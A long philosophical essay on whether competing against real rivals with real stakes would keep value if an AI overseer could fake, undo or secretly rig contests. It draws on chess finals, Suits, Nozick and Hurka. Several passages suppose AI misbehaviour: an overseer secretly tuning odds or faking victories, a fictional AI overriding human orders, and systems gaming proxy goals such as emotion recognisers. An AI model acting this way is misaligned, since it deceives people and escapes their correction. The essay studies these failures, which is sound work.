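# Real rivals and arranged contests in a future run by AI

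## What makes a rival real, and why it matters to an AI that learns human values

When people compete for titles, jobs, customers, votes or territory, they usually face somebody who wants the same thing, and somebody ends up without it. A sufficiently capable AI could change this by supplying opponents on demand, repairing whatever a loser had lost, or adjusting a contest so that it came out well for the people in it. Philosophers, novelists, game designers and AI researchers have each worked on part of the question of whether competition against a real opponent, with something real to lose, has a value that would disappear if an AI supplied only imitations. In this report, an *overseer* is an AI with the power to arrange, stop or undo what happens to people. Nobody has built one, but researchers are already trying to build systems that act on human values, and whether real rivalry is one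 of those values is an open question.

### One chess final, changed three ways

Gukesh Dommaraju of India, then 18, took the world chess championship from Ding Liren of China in Singapore on 12 December 2024. They were tied at 6.5 points before the fourteenth and last game, which Ding lost with a single blunder. The organisers paid $200,000 for every game won and split the rest of the fund equally, so Gukesh received $1.35 million and Ding $1.15 million, according to India TV's *D Gukesh, youngest World Chess champion, earns whopping prize money*. Gukesh wept after winning. In an interview in Delfi's Estonian report *India imelaps tuli ajaloo noorimaks male maailmameistriks*, Ding said he saw a smile and joy on his opponent's face and needed a little time to understand his own mistake. He added that the loss was not unfair, because he had been lucky the day before.

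Ding wanted to win, he did not get back what he lost, and nobody had decided in advance how close the match would be. Each of these can change without the others changing.

If a chess program had played exactly Ding's moves, including the blunder, Gukesh would still have had the title at stake, but his opponent would not have wanted it or felt its loss. A *real rival* is an opponent with interests of its own, who wants to win and can lose something. The program is a *simulated opponent*, which plays the part of a rival but, as far as anyone knows, has no interests of its own. That qualification matters because a program with interests might be a *moral patient*, a being whose welfare counts morally for its own sake. Building a good enough rival would then mean creating someone who could be harmed by losing.

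Suppose Ding does play, but an overseer returns to the loser whatever he lost. Both men may try just as hard on the day, and Ding is still a real rival, since he can lose the game, if only for an evening. But the match no longer has *real stakes*, meaning a loss that lasts after the contest and that nobody will reverse. The money is easy to restore, because another $200,000 for Ding closes the gap. The title is harder to restore because it is a *positional good*, something one person can have only if others do not. Giving it back to Ding takes it from Gukesh, and giving it to both leaves neither with what they played for.

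The rules of the 2026 championship between Gukesh and Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan separate the two kinds of prize. If tie-breaks decide the match, the winner gets $1.3 million and the runner-up $1.2 million, but only the winner gets the title, according to National Herald's *Gukesh vs Sindarov*. ETV Bharat's *Chess Championship 2026 Game 9* (2026) reports that both players said they were glad not to have lost the ninth game, a draw that left Sindarov ahead by 5.5 to 3.5 with five games to play. Some of that relief may have been about money, since each win was again worth $200,000.

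The last change restores the permanent loss and lets the overseer tune the odds in secret. The overseer spoils Ding's sleep after he wins and improves Gukesh's preparation after he loses, until the score is 6.5 each. It does this either to make the final memorable or to help the eighteen-year-old Gukesh grow from a hard test. This is an *engineered contest*, meaning one in which a third party sets the opponent, the difficulty or the odds to produce an effect on the player. The boundary is blurry, because FIDE, the game's governing body, also shapes what happens, for instance by forbidding players to agree a draw before Black's fortieth move. But FIDE publishes its rules beforehand, applies them to both players and lets the players determine who wins. An openly announced handicap falls somewhere in between. A contest can be engineered without secrecy, but secrecy adds a separate wrong because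 both players then believe that the score measures them.

Ordinary life already contains other combinations of these features. A slot machine takes money permanently, at odds its maker chose, but involves no rival. Two friends playing chess in a park are real rivals, with nothing lasting at stake and no one arranging the contest for them. So an argument for one feature may not support the others. A reader commenting on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *High Challenge* wrote that a game is fun for him only if it is a challenge, and a challenge only if he can fail. That is a reason to want the possibility of losing, which a strong enough program can supply.

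### Valued as an end or as a means

Much of the disagreement depends on the distinction between instrumental and final value. Something has *instrumental value* if it is a means to something else, and *final value* if it is worth having for its own sake. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard introduced this pairing of terms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) discusses her work at length. One way to find final value is to keep asking what is good about a thing until the answer no longer refers to something else.

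An AI asked why a title match matters might answer that it makes the players better, draws effort out of them, teaches everyone something about chess and gives the title to whoever played best. If those are the only reasons, rivalry is a means, and any substitute that delivers skill, effort, knowledge and a fair allocation of the title would do. Real matches do badly on some of these counts. Vladimir Kramnik, a former champion, complained that no world title had ever been decided by "such a childish one-move blunder". ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026) rated the ninth game of the Geneva match both the most error-ridden and the most enthralling so far. Anyone who wanted only good chess would watch two programs play. People were enthralled anyway, which suggests they wanted something else, although it could be excitement, which an imitation might also deliver.

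To test whether something, such as rivalry, matters for its own sake, G. E. Moore proposed imagining it in complete isolation and asking whether it would still be good. The test suits a pleasure better than a win, because the difference between beating Ding and beating a program that plays his moves is who the opponent was. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties, which would seem to make the two wins equal. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value*, argue that a thing's final value, meaning its value for its own sake, can also depend on its relation to other things. An original painting may have final value that a copy lacks because of its relation to the artist. A win over a real rival could likewise have final value that a simulated win lacks, because of its relation to the rival.

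They also raise an objection to a similar example, that people may value a dress that belonged to Princess Diana merely as a means to an indirect connection with her. The same objection applies to the win. Gukesh may value it only because it proves how good he is, in which case a sufficiently reliable test would serve him as well. I think the painting example shows that this kind of final value makes sense, but it leaves open whether rivalry has it.

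William Frankena drew up one of the most comprehensive lists of things that philosophers have held good in themselves. It includes "power and experiences of achievement", adventure, honour, esteem, cooperation, peace and security, but not rivalry. The omission is only weak evidence that few philosophers have thought rivalry good in itself, because some items on the list may require a rival. Although a program could give someone the experience of achievement, esteem has to come from somebody.

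A position between the two is that a rivalry might be good in itself because it made two people better than they would have been. Shelly Kagan suggests something similar about the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which may be good for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it. On this view, another method that would have produced the same improvement could not replace the rivalry, just as another pen from the same box could not replace Lincoln's.

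### How an AI could lose a value nobody mentioned

*Value learning* means building an AI that infers what people value and acts on it, because nobody knows how to write out everything people value by hand. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a simple design in which the system builds a causal model of the world, rates the outcomes it could bring about, and takes the action that leads to the best-rated one. People label example outcomes as good or bad, and the system adjusts its ratings using those labels.

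The alternative is to write down a simple goal and hope it is close enough. A *comfort target* is a goal that counts only pleasant experience and the absence of harm. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed something similar. He suggested training a recogniser of positive emotions in faces, voices and body language, then having an intelligent system act to produce many of those emotions. Soares objects that the system would score best by manufacturing vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. If its designers insist on actual humans, the system can drug people, and if they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

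Even an honest emotion recogniser would struggle with a chess final. Gukesh was in tears during what he called the best moment of his life. Asianet Newsable's *World Chess Championship* (2026) quotes him after the ninth game in Geneva saying he had a lot of fun and, a few sentences later, that he was pretty sure his position had been lost at some points in the time scramble. Sindarov called the same game super-stressful.

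*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a small model to show why an AI would worsen a value its goal omits instead of leaving it alone. The model describes the world by *L* attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually more of one attribute means less of another. The AI's goal mentions only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*. If the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute in that state is at its lowest possible value. If one were above that minimum, the AI could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its goal, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

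Their example is a system that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. An even division gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the system's goal includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each while diversity and well-being fall to zero. The system's score rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the total that people care about falls from 20 to about 14.1.

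Rivalry is more exposed than diversity of content, because a comfort target counts every loser's disappointment against the overseer and so directly rewards it for removing the loss. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving an unmentioned attribute to its minimum may be optimal. Their stronger theorem, that people's utility can fall below any given level, needs two further conditions. Pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and the minimum of some unmentioned attribute must be low enough that life gets very bad before the attribute reaches it. People disagree about whether a world with no real rivalry would be very bad, slightly worse or better, and mathematics alone cannot resolve that disagreement.

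Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The AI could hold everything outside its goal at its present level, though they concede this is hard when the attributes are many and unknown. Taken literally, this remedy would preserve feuds as well as chess rivalries. Alternatively, people could revise the goal at regular intervals, provided that the AI changes the world slowly enough for them to react and does not obstruct the revision. This works only if people notice what is being lost, and they might not notice the loss of real rivalry if they had convincing imitations of it.

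Learning from examples does not remove the difficulty either. Soares imagines a training set in which happy people have high ratings and suffering people have low ones. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things that proclaim happiness are valuable, because the set includes no happy-looking machine labeled worthless. Records of human contests have a similar gap. For most of history, anyone who won a game of chess had beaten another person, so the records give little evidence of whether players cared about having a human opponent or only about winning. Soares argues that a safe system would detect such gaps and ask its operators about them, but he lists how to do this as an open problem.

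### Losers, wars and empty wins

In some real contests, the losers die. War fits the definitions at least as well as chess does, because the enemy has its own interests and wants to win, and nobody can reverse a death. Anyone who thinks real rivals and real stakes are good in themselves must explain why they don't count in favour of war, or accept that they count a little and that the deaths outweigh them. Many of the goods people find in games don't need a rival. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun*, a summary of his essays on what would make a future worth living in, recommends replacing low-quality drudgery with high-quality challenge, and a hard mathematical problem is a challenge with no opponent. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, which doesn't mention an opponent either. Real rivals and real stakes also don't guarantee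 that a contest is worth having. Magnus Carlsen, who had won the world chess championship five times in a row, declined to defend his title in 2023 for lack of motivation. On this view, if an overseer could give everyone absorbing challenges without casualties, it is hard to name what they would be missing.

Defenders of real rivalry answer that the challenges might be empty. If an overseer sets the odds so that a player wins half her games, her record reflects the settings and tells her little about herself. Unless she knows this, she is wrong about something she cares about. Finding out may make her value her past wins less. A real rival also resists her, and would have taken the prize if she had not. Ding had the most reason to dispute his defeat, yet he called it not unfair, and a program with nothing to lose could not have made that concession. Moore thought it absurd to prefer a world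 of pure pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure that also contained knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. Someone who agrees can add real contests to the list of what the first world lacks, without claiming that such contests are worth a war.

The dispute is about more than games, because an overseer able to adjust every contest would have no rival itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world order with one decision-maker at the top that can prevent any challenge to itself. In a *multipolar future*, several powers compete and none can control the rest. The powers would still be real rivals, but one of their contests could kill a great many people who never chose to enter it.

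## An overseer that removes every loss

Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and published online in 2002, imagines a computer that becomes a singleton because it is trying to save one dying woman. The computer, Prime Intellect, obeys three laws that its maker, Lawrence, took from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. It may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction. It must obey people unless they tell it to harm somebody. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two laws.

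The trouble comes from the words "through inaction", which oblige Prime Intellect to step in when people are in danger. A law that only forbade it to hurt people would leave them free to run risks. After a gunman opens fire in a television studio, Lawrence orders it to accept more live appearances, and it refuses, because protecting his life outranks obeying him. Later it discovers that its experimental chips let it move and alter matter at a distance. It scans a nearby hospital and finds Caroline Hubert, who is 106, full of tumours and dying of a morphine overdose. It restarts her heart and removes the drug and the tumours. It still doesn't understand human bodies well enough to be sure it can keep her alive, so it builds itself more processors.

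That expansion ends in what the characters call the Change, when Prime Intellect takes control of all matter. Almost six hundred years later, trillions of people live in a world called Cyberspace, where they can have nearly anything they ask for and nobody stays dead. Williams explains that for each possible action, Prime Intellect computes an "action potential", which is the impact of acting, under one of its laws, divided by the impact of not acting. If the figure falls below one, it has to act. When somebody dies, the figure drops to zero and Prime Intellect brings them back. Ordering it not to would be useless, because its duty to protect overrides its duty to obey.

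### Staged deaths and a very hard puzzle

Some people, known as Death Jockeys, respond by making a sport of dying. They sign a contract under which Prime Intellect leaves them in danger until the moment of death, even if they change their minds, and then restores them completely. The pain is real, but Prime Intellect tolerates the sport only on condition that no loss outlasts the contest. When a player begs to be let out, the action potential for intervening stands at 1.06, barely high enough for Prime Intellect to hold back. It was 1.12 until a contract with no time limit left a woman named AnneMarie permanently withdrawn from the world, doing nothing but stimulating the pleasure centres of her own brain. After that lasting loss, the figure fell to 0.99, and the sport survived only because Prime Intellect began requiring time limits in the contracts.

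Ranks stop meaning much as well. Caroline was the thirty-seventh oldest person alive when Prime Intellect rescued her, and centuries later she still is, since nobody ahead of her dies. According to *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, she finds this more of a bore than an accomplishment. She is prouder of having had rabies. Prime Intellect took 56 hours to realise that it couldn't repair her nervous system and to rebuild her another way, so she is the only inhabitant of Cyberspace who has been dead for any length of time. Some people are impressed because she did not survive. No Death Jockey can match that by signing a contract, because it resulted from the overseer's mistake.

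Difficulty is easy to supply. Lawrence lives on an island on a private planet and screens visitors with a survival puzzle, the Task, in which they must reach a wrecked spaceship, repair it and fly it to him. Four or five people a day have tried for nearly two hundred years, and of roughly 300,000 in all, eight have arrived. Five of those were Death Jockeys who congratulated him on an excellent puzzle and left. The Task is extremely hard, but people who fail it lose nothing that lasts. Lawrence isn't much of a rival either, because although he would like to be left alone, he also sets the odds. When Caroline ignores the ship's engines, builds a boat, and rows and sails for 186 days, he could have Prime Intellect sink her. He lets her land because he gave his word, and resolves to make the planet bigger.

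Caroline and Lawrence's argument on the island is the closest thing in the novel to a real contest. Caroline wants Prime Intellect to undo the Change, and Lawrence has worked for years to keep it stable. She talks to it while he protests, and the action potential for undoing the Change falls from 4.6 to 1.12. Then Lawrence gives in and pushes it below one himself. The system collapses, and the two of them wake up on an Earth with no other people. In his essay *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams explains that another day of life is now worth working for because they can't be sure of having it. But he also toys with an unwritten ninth chapter in which they wake up back in Cyberspace. In that case Prime Intellect arranged the contest because it had concluded that they needed the hardship, and they couldn't have told it from a real one while it lasted.

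Caroline tells Prime Intellect that to be human you need "something to fight, to resist, to work for". On an empty Earth she has plenty to work for but no opponent, so the novel makes a better case for real stakes than for real rivals. Even real stakes may not be enough. Williams knew blackjack players who had mastered card counting and could hardly hide their boredom as they won or lost tens of thousands of dollars an hour. The money was real, but they knew from their spreadsheets that each win or loss was a small fluctuation in a steady long-term gain. Their boredom is better evidence than anything in the plot, because a novelist decides how his characters feel.

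### Danger by arrangement

Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher who worked on how to map human values onto AI goals, wrote a story about an overseer that supplies adventure instead of ease. In *Just another day in Utopia* (2011), the Machines let people choose how much excitement, pain and safety they want, and Ishtar has chosen a lot of excitement. She wakes up locked in a safe on a crashing plane and discovers that her enemy, Nero the 2nd, has kidnapped her lover Ted and wants a Stradivarius violin as ransom.

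Nero is a person. A mutual friend tells Ishtar that he is doing well and might even welcome a romance with her. The gangsters and samurai who chase her are robots, because more people want to be evil masterminds than are willing to be minions. So Ishtar has one real rival and many simulated opponents, although Armstrong never makes clear what Nero would lose if she beat him.

Ishtar's own losses are limited, but some of them last. The Machines would not let the fall from the plane kill her, but it could hurt her and embarrass her badly in front of her friends. If Nero "kills" Ted, Ted will feel honour-bound never to see her again. If Nero gets the violin, he may destroy it and end her attempt to rediscover how Stradivari made his instruments. She asked for consequences of this kind. Her rival and the stakes are real, but the Machines arrange the contest, with her general consent, and decide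 how well she does. When she faints after hitting a tree, she takes it as a sign that they have granted her only a partial success.

The consent doesn't cover everyone affected. When Nero burns a violin, nobody else can hear it either, and one early reader suggested that the Machines should instead bar only Ishtar from hearing it. A painter in the story has spent two centuries shaping a landscape with his safety level at zero, and it has been completely destroyed twice. He has no rival, his losses are permanent, and he refuses all help. Yet when Ishtar lands in his oak tree, he remarks that it feels planned, and she agrees. Refusing the Machines' protection doesn't keep him out of an adventure they are arranging for someone else.

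### Four goals for one final

Suppose two people are about to play a final. The winner will gain 10 units of enjoyment and the loser will lose 6, a total of 4. The overseer could instead have each of them play a program and tell each that they beat the other. Both gain 10, a total of 20.

| The overseer's goal | Real final | Two programs | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise reported enjoyment | 4 | 20 | Two programs |
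| Minimise harm | 6 units of harm | None | Two programs, or no match |
| Satisfy informed preferences | Depends on the players | Depends on the players | Real final if each values a true result at more than 8 units |
| Preserve contests between persons | One contest | None | Real final |

An overseer that maximises reported enjoyment gains 16 units by faking the final. Only 6 of these come from sparing the loser. The other 10 come from giving out a second victory, which no honest final can do because winning is a positional good. The overseer would therefore still prefer the fake if people learned to lose cheerfully. Even if losing didn't reduce enjoyment, an honest final would total 10 units and a faked one 20. These figures depend on both players believing what the overseer tells them, and experiments with human and computer opponents suggest that such beliefs affect enjoyment.

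If the goal is only to minimise harm, the two programs are no better than cancelling the match, since neither hurts anyone. An overseer that counted deception as a harm would cancel the match. Prime Intellect is less bleak than this because its second law also requires it to give people what they ask for.

An overseer that satisfies *informed preferences*, meaning what the players would want if they understood the options, can't decide what to do from the enjoyment figures alone. If the players are evenly matched, each can expect 2 units from a real final, the average of 10 for winning and minus 6 for losing, and 10 from a fake one. A player who cares only about enjoyment would accept the fake and ask the overseer to make her forget having agreed. A player who would give up more than 8 units of enjoyment for a true result would want the real final. Timing matters too, because the same player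 may want a real final beforehand and regret it after losing. If only one player wants a real final, the overseer can't provide it without an opponent willing to risk losing.

An overseer with the goal of preserving contests between persons would always choose the real final, even if the loser lost 600 units or neither player wanted to play. This goal doesn't cover stakes, so the overseer could hold the match and then give the loser his money back. Informed preference is the most plausible of the four goals because it is the only one that depends on what the players would want, but it requires the overseer to know how much they value a true result.

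### The case for comfort

A *hedonist* holds that pleasure is the only thing good for its own sake and pain the only thing bad for its own sake. On that view the 20 units are better. Each player's evening feels exactly as a real victory would have. Anyone who claims that the deceived winner is worse off has to say when she is worse off. She isn't while she is celebrating, and she isn't afterwards if she never learns the truth. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, wrote that, prejudice aside, the children's game of push-pin was as valuable as music and poetry if it gave as much pleasure. By the same reasoning, beating a program would be as valuable as beating a person if it gave as much pleasure.

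Hedonists can also explain why people feel that winning matters beyond the pleasure of it. Roger Crisp, in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), traces the high regard for accomplishment to unreflective practices among our distant ancestors, which gives some reason to doubt that accomplishment is good in itself. Williams offers a similar explanation, although his novel usually opposes hedonism. He writes that ease leaves people dissatisfied because dissatisfaction drives them to do things that prolong their lives and perpetuate the species. That would explain why Caroline craves something to fight, but it wouldn't show that she is right to want it.

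Comfort could defeat itself by boring people, but a powerful enough overseer could cure the boredom directly. Williams argues that happiness is a state while life is a process, and that solving a Rubik's Cube is pleasant because finishing it changes the person who does it. On this view, the hundredth fake victory would be worth much less than 10 units. Williams considers curing the boredom by rewiring people to be content with an unchanging life, or by having them periodically forget, and says that rewiring raises the question of whether they would still be human, or even alive. His objection then changes from the claim that comfort makes people unhappy to the claim that some kinds of happiness are not worth having, which a hedonist denies.

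Real contests also have losers. In a knockout tournament with 128 players, only one becomes champion, and 64 lose their first match. Outside sport, people can lose their livelihoods or their lives. Williams's list of frustrated characters includes a man named Fred, who is frustrated because Prime Intellect prevents him from killing anybody. Ending murder seems worth giving up whatever value real stakes have.

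People who praise struggle have also mostly survived it. Even Ding, who was gracious in defeat, went home with nearly half the prize money. The people who lost most in real contests are often dead, so we can't ask them. Caroline is a complicated case because she had been old and in constant pain and knew what she was asking for. But when she makes her speech about needing something to fight, she has a young, healthy body that Prime Intellect gave her. As Lawrence tells her, most people in Cyberspace are glad to be rid of pain and death, yet she and Lawrence end their world without asking them.

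This last point seems to me the hardest to answer, and it doesn't depend on hedonism. Someone can think real stakes are valuable in themselves and still think nobody should impose them on a person who would rather be comfortable.

### Nozick's machine and the pull of the familiar

The best-known reply to hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked by stimulating your brain. You could choose your experiences in advance, and then you would float in a tank, believing that you were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse, which they would have no reason to do if pleasure were all that mattered to them. He suggested that people want to do certain things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact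 with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

Someone who falsely believes she has won a final is briefly in a version of Nozick's experience machine. But she has lost less than the person in the tank, because she really did sit at the board and find good moves. Only the opponent and the result were false. If the overseer told her she was playing a program, even the result would be true. So Nozick's argument counts heavily against faking victories and much less against honest play with machines. Somebody could refuse the tank because she wants to act, to know the truth or to be with her friends, and still not care whether she ever has a human rival.

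It is also unclear how much a refusal proves. Plugging in means abandoning the life you have, so people may refuse because of *status quo bias*, a preference for the present state of affairs just because it is the present one. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard therefore asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them that their real selves were in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% stayed, and when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% stayed. If a desire for reality explained why people refuse Nozick's offer, far more of the students should have left. Attachment to a familiar life can't be the whole explanation either, since a little over half gave one up for a reality they knew nothing about.

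Dan Weijers, in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), tried to remove the bias altogether. When he gave participants Nozick's version of the choice, 84% were against connecting, as expected. He then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and who now had to settle in one or the other. Nearly all the stranger's best experiences had happened in the machine. Asked what would be best for the stranger, 55% chose the machine. Weijers concluded that a fairer version of the thought experiment gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism. Nozick's reasons against connecting still stand, but they no longer have the near-unanimous verdict that seemed to support them.

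Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a general check for this bias in 2006, the *reversal test*. People who object to both reducing and increasing something should be able to explain why the present amount is right. Few people who would miss real stakes want to bring back duelling, so they need such an explanation. They may have a good one, for instance that today's contests are mostly voluntary and duels often were not. The bias also makes it hard for an overseer to find out what people value by asking them. People would probably have voted against Cyberspace the day before the Change, and to keep it six hundred years later.

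## Suits's utopia of games and the need for an opponent

Several of Williams's characters find life in Cyberspace empty, but Bernard Suits, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo in Canada, thought that people with every need met would still have something worth doing. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he retells Aesop's fable of the grasshopper who played all summer while the ant stored food. His Grasshopper is starving and won't let his disciples feed him, because he thinks play is what life is for. Before he dies, he explains what a game is and why people in an ideal world would spend their lives playing.

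### What counts as a game

On Suits's definition, a player pursues a goal that can be understood without reference to the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, so a golfer can't walk up to the hole and drop the ball in. The player accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible. In *Games and the Good* (2006), by Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, Hurka illustrates this last condition with a farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine. His method is inefficient, but he would use a machine if he could, so he isn't playing a game. A professional golfer who cares only about money is still playing, because he has to accept the rules of golf to earn money from it.

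Opponents can be part of a game's goal, as in a sprint, where each runner tries to cross the line before the others. They can also be obstacles. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen notes in *Competition as Cooperation* (2016) that Suits counts opponents as obstacles alongside physical barriers and constraining rules. Under Suits's definition, then, a cliff can serve as an obstacle just as a goalkeeper can.

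Suits puts no limit on what players may lose, either. In a chapter that the game-studies scholar Liam Mitchell calls generally neglected, two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, want a game without rules and settle on a fight to the death. But they agree on a time to begin, so each gives up the chance to win by killing the other sooner. For Suits, that one restriction makes the fight a game. His account of games therefore includes both real rivals who risk their lives and a solo climber who has no rival.

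### Nothing left to do but play

Suits's argument about utopia works by elimination. Suppose machines make everything people want and people operate them by thought alone. Nobody then has to work, manage other people's work or divide up scarce goods. Suppose also that psychology has advanced so far that nobody lacks love, approval or admiration. With nobody in need or danger, there are no good deeds left to do. Everything knowable is already known, so inquiry is over. Suits thinks art disappears as well, because artists need hopes, frustrations and conflicts as material and the utopians have none. The utopians can then strive for something only by playing a game, which means choosing a harder way to reach a goal, for its own sake, when an easier way is available.

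The old occupations return in this form. One utopian builds houses by carpentry, although he could order them telepathically, because carpentry takes more skill. Another investigates scientific questions without looking up the answers already on file, as someone doing a crossword avoids looking at the solution.

Suits's argument by elimination rules out fewer activities than he supposes. People can talk with friends or listen to music without putting any obstacle in their own way. Aristotle ranked contemplation above activities that aim at a further result, and the utopians could contemplate all day. Hurka accepts only the weaker claim that playing games is one good among several. That claim still matters for an overseer that has taken over all useful work, because it means that people's efforts could keep some value after nobody needs the results.

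In Suits's utopia, a tennis player needs an opponent, unlike a carpenter, and there should be plenty of volunteers because nobody has to work. Her opponent's reason for wanting to beat her is less obvious, since he already has all the goods and admiration he wishes for. But winning is a positional good, so it stays scarce even in this utopia, and he can still want it.

The Grasshopper ends with a worry about this world, imagining that the carpenters and researchers decide their lives are hardly worth living if they are merely games. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones and that solved problems need solving again. They convince others, denounce the computers as enemies of humanity and finally outlaw them. Eventually everybody believes that carpentry and science are necessary for survival. Anyone who learned that these were games would feel that his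 whole life had been nothing. The Grasshopper concludes that most people can't find life worth living unless they believe they are doing something useful.

Yet once the machines are illegal, the belief is partly true, because nobody gets a house unless somebody builds one. The utopians have given themselves real stakes by getting rid of the overseer, as Caroline does in Williams's novel. To keep its place, an overseer could instead give them the belief without the stakes, by hiding the machines and letting the carpenters think people would freeze without their work.

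### A solo climb and a race up the same route

In *From test to contest* (1975), the American philosopher of sport Scott Kretchmar explains more exactly what an opponent adds. He defines a test as something a person might or might not manage, so there is no test if success is certain or impossible. A climber who gets halfway up a mountain on one attempt and three-quarters of the way on the next has failed twice, however much she has improved. If the last half mile to the summit is easy, that stretch is exercise and not part of the test.

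A contest requires two people who face the same test and are each committed to doing better at it than the other. Both want to score points and each wants to score more, so their aims aren't opposite. They also have to watch each other, because they can't tell from the test alone how well they need to do.

Suppose Maya tries to climb a route alone within four hours. She takes three hours and fifty minutes, so she passes her test. The next week Leo races her up the same route. She again takes three hours and fifty minutes, but he takes three hours and forty, so she passes the test but loses the contest. When they race again on wet rock, she takes four hours and twenty minutes and he takes four and a half hours, so she fails the test but wins the contest.

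A program could take Leo's place and show his progress on Maya's watch. If it only replays his earlier climb, it gives her a new time to beat, which is a harder test. A better program could speed up when she does and slow down when she tires. Maya might not be able to tell this from racing Leo, but she is the only climber taking the test, and nobody is disappointed when she wins. The program has turned the contest back into a test, although a much richer one than a stopwatch provides.

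Even people sometimes use each other this way. Kretchmar cites the tennis champion Billie Jean King, who said she could become so absorbed in how the ball came over the net that she stopped thinking of her opponent as an opponent. At those moments her opponent gave her an excellent test, and a good enough machine might have done the same.

Kretchmar finds a "sweet tension" in both tests and contests and doesn't rank one above the other, but in some later work he favours tests. In *Why a Focus on Sporting Tests Would Reveal an Alternate Story*, Kretchmar (2019) suggests that historians might compare sport to hunting instead of war if they looked at people trying to solve physical problems well, rather than better than somebody else. Howe (2019), in *Not Everything is a Contest*, argues that some sports don't aim to settle who is better. If they are right, a world of tests without contests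 would keep a good deal of sport, but nobody would beat anybody else.

### Difficulty without a rival

Hurka's account of why games are good gives little reason to regret that loss. He argues that building a successful business is an achievement, while tying a shoelace normally isn't, mainly because building the business is hard. Good games are hard by design, so succeeding at them is good in itself. Someone who accepts the rules because they make the game hard gains a second good, since she loves something valuable for the feature that makes it valuable.

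Hurka uses a model that he calls artificial to show how complexity adds value. Each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unconnected achievements are therefore worth seven units. If the same seven form a pyramid, with four goals at the bottom serving two in the middle, which serve one at the top, the bottom goals are worth one unit each, the middle ones three each and the top one seven, for a total of seventeen.

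If the top goal is winning a chess match, a player who achieves all seven goals gets seventeen units, and one who achieves everything except the win gets ten, since a missed goal adds nothing. Hurka accepts this result. The baseball player Pete Rose's team won the 1975 World Series, and Hurka says that even if Rose's opponents played as well as he did, Rose's play was intrinsically better than theirs.

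On this account, then, winning matters regardless of who loses. Beating a program that set the same problems as a human grandmaster would give the winner the same seventeen units. A program might even be a better opponent than most people, because Hurka says good games are neither too hard nor too easy, and a program could adjust its strength to each player. But it must not deceive the player. Hurka thinks the person in Nozick's experience machine lacks a rational connection to reality, and that achievement requires a justified belief that one's efforts will succeed. If the program secretly blundered to let a player win, she would not have the kind of achievement she thought she had. Nothing in Hurka's argument would count against a program that played as well as it could at an announced strength.

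Hurka also offers a way to avoid praising war for its difficulty. People who dislike the idea that a genocide gains any value from being difficult can say that difficulty adds value only to activities with good or neutral aims.

Tasioulas disagrees with Hurka and holds that the main good in games is play, not achievement. *Games and the Good Life* defends a view that includes both. None of these views shows that games need a human rival, because people can have fun and achieve something by playing against a machine.

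### Opponents who do each other good

Robert Simon, another philosopher of sport, gives opponents a larger role. He describes competition as a mutual quest for excellence, in which players help each other develop and display their abilities and winning is only a sign of having performed well. On a view like this, according to an essay on Santa Clara University's website, opponents owe it to each other to try their best, not to cheat and not to try to demean each other. The essay mentions the "tennis clap", in which a player taps the racket against their hand a few times after an opponent's good shot.

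A program can help Maya improve, but she can't help it in return, so replacing Leo with a program ends the mutual part of the quest. It may not damage the rest. If excellence is the purpose, a program that identified exactly which weakness she should work on could be more useful than Leo. Simon's view supports real rivals only if it matters that each player is doing something for somebody else.

Nguyen thinks the view also misdescribes what players do. A basketball player who wanted above all to develop and display his skill would pass up an easy two-point shot for a spectacular lay-up. Two players really trying to make each other excellent would take turns setting problems that were hard but manageable. Nguyen points out that people already do this and call it training. A well-tuned machine could also set such problems.

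In his own account, players can be entirely selfish during the game and still do each other good. He uses *striving play* to mean playing a game for the value of the struggle rather than the value of winning. Such a player tries hard to win, because otherwise there would be no struggle, but she can drop that aim once she has had the struggle. If Leo is a striving player too, Maya gives him the struggle he wants by trying to beat him. Whether this succeeds depends on the design of the game and on how well the players suit it and each other. For example, a four-foot-tall man would have a better contest with Michael Jordan at darts than at basketball.

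Nguyen supports this with a story about a guest whose aggression ruined the conversation at his house. Nguyen got out a board game, and the guest set about destroying everyone else's position. The others began to enjoy themselves, although the guest had no wish to please them. This is good evidence that an opponent doesn't need to be kind. But an opponent who doesn't need to be kind is also easier to replace, since a program with no intentions could have presented the same threats on the board.

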